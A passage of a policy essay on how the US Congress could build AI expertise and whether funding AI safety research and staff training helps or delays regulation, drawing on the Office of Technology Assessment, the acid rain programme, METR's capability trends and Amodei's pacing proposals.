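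Enforcement was poor long before the dispute. In *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*, Stretton told a House committee that the House kept no records of fellows. The Senate requires reports on who pays each fellow and how much, but about 16% of those filed between 1988 and 2016 did not say who paid. Neither chamber appears to have tightened its rules since 2023.

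TechCongress offers a partial alternative. It no longer takes corporate money, and it avoids applicants who want to work only on AI. However, its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress but just under a third can, mainly because offices lack the money.

### The office Congress closed

Moore partly blames Congress's shortage of technical experts on the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Committees asked for studies and the board decided which ones to approve. For each study, the staff assembled a panel of academics, company representatives and other interested people, who criticised the work but didn't control the text. The final report described several policy options and their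 likely effects but did not recommend one, which made it useful to members who disagreed.

By 1995 the OTA had published roughly 750 reports. It had a permanent staff of about 140 and an annual budget of about $22 million, a little under $50 million in today's money. Spending on AI lobbying in 2025 was more than twice that adjusted budget.

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to shrink government, and they closed the office because they wanted to begin with Congress's own budget. Critics said its studies took too long, often more than a year, and duplicated work done elsewhere. Some conservatives also considered it biased, partly because of its sceptical reports on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office just by funding it again.

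Several members of Congress have tried to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, including Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House until 2015 and proposed it repeatedly. In 2018 the House rejected an amendment that would have provided $2.5 million. House appropriators included $6 million in a spending bill the following year, but the final law left it out. A review commissioned by Congress recommended strengthening its existing agencies instead, and Congress largely did so.

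### What replaced it, and what other parliaments use

The main successor is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO set up the team in 2019 and expanded it to more than 100 people. They write two-page summaries of new technologies and long assessments, including one in 2025 on the environmental and human effects of generative AI. The team benefits from GAO's reputation and its experience of examining federal agencies. Unlike the OTA, it has no board of legislators, so members may feel less attached to its work. But a majority that dislikes one study would find it harder to abolish GAO than it was to abolish the OTA, which was a small separate office. Even so, a House spending bill in 2025 would have cut GAO's budget by about half, although Congress didn't adopt the cut.

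Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is much smaller. It began in 1989 with charitable donations, and Parliament took over the funding a few years later. Its board includes members of both houses and outside scientists. The staff, helped by doctoral students on short placements, interview people with different views and write briefings of about four pages. Outside experts check the drafts. The office published an explainer on AI in December 2023 and a briefing on its policy implications a month later. It can summarise research well, but it is too small to investigate a difficult technical dispute for a year.

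Austria's parliament commissioned a report on AI from the technology assessment institute of the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The report, delivered in November 2024, included warnings about modified malicious code and the use of generative AI for personalised fraud, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). Commissioning reports gives a small parliament access to specialists it couldn't afford to employ full-time. But the institute depends on parliament for future commissions, and a written report can't cover questions that first come up during a vote.

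The British format clearly suits AI better than the OTA's, because an 18-month study may describe models that are already out of date. Congress would still need people who could examine a claim in depth, so short briefings from a permanent team such as GAO's would probably serve it better than a revived OTA that produced only long studies.

These bodies could also teach. The California Council on Science and Technology, which the state legislature established in 1988, runs an AI academy for legislative staff, according to Government Technology's *Academy on AI Offers Educational Resources to Lawmakers*. The council runs it with two philanthropic organisations, the Omidyar Network and the Kapor Foundation, so training from a public body isn't necessarily funded only by the public.

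### Disclosure, review and public money

Lawmakers should at least know who funds the people who teach and advise them. Disclosures have to name the original donor, because the organisation that pays a fellow may only be passing money on. Stretton found that one fellow had named AAAS as the source of their pay when the money came from an engineers' association. A form that listed only Horizon would similarly omit the original donor, Coefficient Giving. Stretton wanted the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rules and both chambers to put the forms online. The same rules could apply to courses and company tours.

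Disclosing conflicts of interest can backfire if people rely on it too much. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were high exaggerated more if they had to reveal this, and the guessers didn't discount their advice enough to make up for it. Disclosure also doesn't tell a beginner what a biased teacher has left out.

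People who disagree with the teacher can identify what the teacher has left out. Before a course on AI risk, the organisers could send the syllabus to an engineer at an AI company, a researcher worried about loss of control, someone who thinks that worry is exaggerated, and a specialist in biased systems. Each would name the weakest claim and the most important omission. In the example of the ten studies, a sceptical reviewer would point out the four failures the company had omitted. The organisers could reject a criticism, but they would have to publish it with the syllabus.

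The reviewers shouldn't have a veto, or the course may include only what nobody objects to. The organisers also shouldn't give every view equal time when the evidence for one is much stronger. Publishing a syllabus is easy enough. For example, a 2026 filing with the U.S. House of Representatives for a series of talks on conservative policy lists the speakers and describes individual sessions.

Public funding would address the problem more directly because the organisers wouldn't need a donor. If a three-day course costs $5,000 per person, Congress could teach 500 aides a year for $2.5 million, about 2% of 2025 spending on AI lobbying. Congress could also pay experts enough to stay. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that more money for expert staff would reduce the need for fellowships.

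Public funding brings political risks, as the OTA's closure showed. A majority party could choose teachers it agrees with, though a board with equal numbers from each party would make that harder. It could also cancel a course it dislikes, but funding the course for several years at a time would offer some protection. Company engineers and campaigners could still speak, but a publicly funded organiser would choose the speakers and could put an engineer and a critic in the same session.

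## Does this proposal help regulation or delay it?

Research and training can prepare a government to regulate AI or give it an excuse not to. Supporters call the proposal a low-regret policy, one worth adopting under most views of the future. Critics reply that politicians who fund studies can claim to be dealing with the problem while AI companies carry on as before. Which side is right depends mainly on how long the research takes, how soon serious harm might come, and whether the government makes any rules in the meantime.

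### Why few people would regret it

If AI turns out to be much less dangerous than many researchers fear, a government that funded safety research will have lost some money, but it will have better tests and officials who understand a technology they use every day. If AI turns out to be very dangerous, the same government will have a head start on managing the risks. A strict licensing law is a bigger gamble because it could prevent a disaster or hold back useful products without making anyone safer.

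People who disagree about regulation can support the same research. Someone who wants to ban superintelligence expects a better test to show that the danger is real, while a sceptic expects it to show the opposite.

Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, recommends funding alignment research when regulation is politically impossible. Fox wrote in March 2025 that lawmakers had little to gain from restricting AI because few voters were paying attention to it. Fox thought an accident, job losses or an unforeseen event would probably change that within one to three years. In the meantime, governments could spend much more on alignment research, since politicians of all parties want to prevent engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids. Fox estimated that the world spent less than $400 million a year on this research. The total would rise almost tenfold if the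 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes gave 1% of their government research budgets to a "Global Alignment Fund".

Fox adds that even failure would be useful, because if a large, well-funded effort found no way to control very capable AI, policymakers would have a much better reason to restrict it. But someone has to decide that the effort has failed, and researchers can nearly always ask for more time.

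The public became concerned about AI risk roughly when Fox expected, after the incidents of summer 2026, so the case for funding research alone is weaker than it was. But regulation may still be impossible to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. Research funding is one of the few AI measures that Congress and the president might both accept.

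In August 2026 members of the Institute for Progress published a longer list of cautious measures. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether governments should slow AI down, so they looked for steps that would make sense either way. Each had to:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
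- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse

Several of the 23 recommendations closely resemble the research half of the proposal, but none concerns teaching lawmakers. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the federal testing centre, CAISI, at least $84 million a year. They also want DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund research on verification, meaning ways for rivals to check how each other's AI chips are being used without seeing any secrets. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on verification.

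But the list also includes binding laws. Fist and colleagues want Congress to protect whistleblowers, make developers report safety incidents, require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers, and tighten export controls on chip-making equipment. If these are low-regret too, a cautious government can do more than fund research and hold courses.

The label also depends on who is judging. Two of the recommendations would make it easier to build data centres and supply them with electricity. People who think AI is already advancing too fast might regret both very much.

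### How a study can take the place of a rule

Once a government has funded research, opponents of a rule can ask to wait for the results. Most studies raise new questions, so opponents can ask for another delay when the results arrive.

Waiting can also make regulation harder, and a rule that can't pass today may have even less chance in three years. Fox warns that AI companies have reason to use a quiet period to become essential to the economy and the armed forces, and to speed up their own research until governments can no longer follow it. Fox uses this warning to help argue for funding alignment, but it is also an argument against doing only that.

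Lawmakers can also trade research for a promise not to regulate. The Obernolte and Trahan draft, for example, would make CAISI permanent and ban new state AI regulations for three years.

### Ten years of research on acid rain

Acid rain is the best-known American example of studying a problem instead of acting on it. Coal-fired power stations released sulphur dioxide, which made rain and lakes downwind more acidic. In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program to study the problem for ten years. The program spent more than $500 million, or roughly $1.5 billion in today's money. That averages $150 million a year, 15 times the most that CAISI can receive for fiscal 2026.

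President Reagan's administration opposed new limits on emissions, saying the science was too uncertain. In January 1984 Reagan proposed doubling the research budget instead. But the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had already reported in 1981 that sensitive lakes needed a large cut in acid deposition. In 1983 it found that deposition in eastern North America would fall roughly in proportion to emissions. Lawmakers had much of the evidence they needed before the ten-year programme was half finished.

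The programme's 1987 interim report concluded that the damage was limited and unlikely to get much worse soon. Critics objected that its summary counted a lake as acidic only if the pH was below 5, although some fish die out in less acidic water. The director resigned shortly afterwards.

In November 1990 Congress finally ordered annual sulphur dioxide emissions to be cut by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, mostly by giving power stations a limited number of tradable allowances. The programme published its final assessment the following year, too late to influence the vote. The main change had been political. George H. W. Bush had promised action in his 1988 campaign, and in 1989 George Mitchell of Maine, a state that suffered from the pollution, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader.

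The research did affect the details of the law. Allowances depended partly on how much each power station had emitted in the past, and the 1990 Act defines a station's "actual 1985 emission rate" as the figure in the programme's emissions inventory. That inventory proved more useful to the people drafting the law than the assessment of whether acid rain was a serious problem.

The delay was probably expensive. The economists Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated in 2005 that by 2010 the acid rain rules would bring benefits worth $122 billion a year at a cost of $3 billion. The benefits were smaller in the early years, but one year of delay could still easily have cost more than the whole research programme. Most of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which the programme had largely overlooked during its ten years of research because it concentrated on lakes,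 forests and crops.

The research programme gave Byrd, other coal-state politicians and Reagan a respectable reason for a delay they already wanted, but it may not have caused the delay. Without it, the coal-state politicians could still have blocked a bill, and Reagan could have vetoed one.

Fist and colleagues prefer a different precedent, Project Vela, which the American government set up in 1959 to detect nuclear explosions. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they couldn't agree on how to verify a ban. Research is a much better reason for waiting when the rule can't work without it. Negotiators wouldn't sign a ban unless they could detect cheating, whereas Congress could have limited sulphur dioxide in 1983 with what it already knew.

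### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new kind of AI will cause $100 billion in harm, and a rule that costs $20 billion would prevent it. Doing nothing would cost $30 billion on average, so acting now is better.

But a study could show for certain whether the harm is real. If the government waits for the result, it pays for the rule only in the 30% of cases where it needs one, so the average cost falls from 20 to 6. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 14 for the study.

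This assumes that a real harm won't arrive before the study is finished. Let q be the chance that it does. Waiting then costs 0.3 × [100q + 20(1 − q)], which is 6 + 24q. If q is 0.25, waiting costs 12, still less than acting now. Once q exceeds 14/24, or about 0.58, acting now is better.

Changing the assumptions moves that threshold a long way:

| Assumption | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Acting now is better if q is above |
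|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 6 + 24q | 0.58 |
| The harm is 1,000 | 20 | 6 + 294q | 0.05 |
| The harm is 1,000 but has only a 3% chance | 20 | 0.6 + 29.4q | 0.66 |
| The government can repeal the rule after the study | 8.8 | 6 + 24q | 0.12 |
| A rule written today has only an 80% chance of working | 26 | 6 + 24q | 0.83 |

In the fourth row, the rule's cost is spread evenly over ten years and the study takes two years. The government adopts the rule, studies the problem, and repeals the rule if the harm isn't real, so an unnecessary rule costs 4 instead of 20. Acting first is then much more attractive, even if the harm is fairly unlikely to come soon. In practice, repeal may be difficult because agencies and companies that benefit from the rule will defend it.

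The last row favours research. Without good tests, a rule may not stop the harm it targets. If a rule written today had less than a two-thirds chance of working, it would be worse than doing nothing, and the government should wait for the study no matter how large q is.

Waiting for evidence is also much easier to justify when the study is short. Suppose a real harm has the same chance of arriving each year. In the original example, waiting ten years for an answer, as Congress did with acid rain, is a mistake if that chance is above about 8% a year. The threshold rises to 25% for a three-year grant and to more than 80% for a six-month evaluation.

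### How fast AI is moving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, produces the best-known measure of the pace of AI. It estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now reaches 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

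At a doubling every 3.6 months, the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete grows about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three. If the trend held, a three-year research project that began today would end when models could complete tasks that take a person more than 13 working years. Britain's Alignment Project took seven months to make its first awards, long enough for that length to grow almost fourfold.

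The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that is only about four months of progress.

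What the trend means for ordinary work is less clear. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI performance inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's, and Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, real dangers may arrive more slowly than the chart suggests. But a hacker's task is often closer to METR's tests than to office work, because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails.

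If some forecasters are right, grants that end in 2029 will be too late to inform the first rules on AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They made these forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

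AI could speed up safety research too, but perhaps some parts of it more than others. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Regulators need new evaluations more than almost anything else. If AI is much better at writing software than at designing tests for AI, capabilities will keep advancing faster than the tests.

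None of this gives a value for q, because a time horizon measures ability, not harm. But a faster pace raises q for any study of a given length. It also makes a rule based on today's tests more likely to fail. That is a reason both to fund quick work on tests and not to wait for slow work on everything else.

### Which rules could start now?

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law that would go much further than research and training. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants Congress to require five things. They differ a great deal in how much research and expert staff they need first:

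| Amodei's principle | What could start now | What needs research or staff first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before companies train a frontier model or use it internally | Reports of serious incidents; a duty to write the assessments | Methods for judging whether an assessment is any good |
| Compulsory testing by the government or licensed testers | Access to models; the tests that already exist | Tests for loss of control; an agreed level of unacceptable risk |
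| Evaluators inside companies, with access much like an employee's | A legal right of entry | Enough qualified evaluators |
| A wait before a much stronger model can help build its successors | A fixed number of days | A definition of "much stronger"; ways to detect cheating |
| Limits on how fast the whole industry advances | Very little | Ways to measure progress and verify compliance |

Incident reporting needs the least preparation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including one caused by a model they use only internally. Officials need some training to understand the reports, but not a new science of AI risk. Regulation would also help research in this case, because the reports would give researchers better data, much as the inventory of power stations did in the 1980s.

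Evaluators inside companies need legal powers as well as expertise. METR's staff had unusually good access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Training would not let an evaluator publish what a contract allows the company to redact. A law could at least require companies to let evaluators show such evidence to a regulator.

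A regulator must also be able to punish violations that the evaluators find. In September, Amodei made an earlier proposal for independent monitoring and compared it to banking supervision. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banking supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Research and training can't give a regulator that power.

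Deciding when to block a model is much harder. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop a company from releasing or even training a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a clear procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is too weak. Lifland still wants the government to have this power, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risk against their own profit. Better research would make these decisions easier to defend in court, and better training would help officials make them.

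The waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because days are easy to count. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days and letting a qualified agency extend the period. An official would still have to decide which models are capable enough to be covered, and check that the company isn't secretly using one in its research. Lifland's modelling suggests that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. That is less time than the Alignment Project took to choose its first grants. A short delay helps most if safety researchers already have the money, staff and access to use it.

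Limits on the whole industry depend most on new research. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, because those tools don't yet exist. Fist and colleagues' verification programme is meant to supply some of them. As with nuclear testing, the United States and China are unlikely to accept a limit if neither can tell whether the other is obeying it.

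In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that even with a federal law, states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that obey the law should still be liable for harm they cause carelessly. His approach is the opposite of the bargain in the Obernolte and Trahan draft, and would leave some rules in force while research continues.

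Congress could also make delay bad for the companies that might otherwise benefit from it. In 1984, while it was still waiting for results on acid rain, it passed a law on hazardous waste with what lawyers call "hammer" provisions. If the Environmental Protection Agency failed to set treatment standards by certain dates, the law would automatically ban companies from putting the untreated waste in landfills. That gave industry a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency issued the last main set in May 1990, when the final deadline fell. An AI law could take much the same approach by funding research on tests for loss of control and giving CAISI 18 months to approve one. If CAISI missed the deadline, every new frontier model would face a long waiting period.
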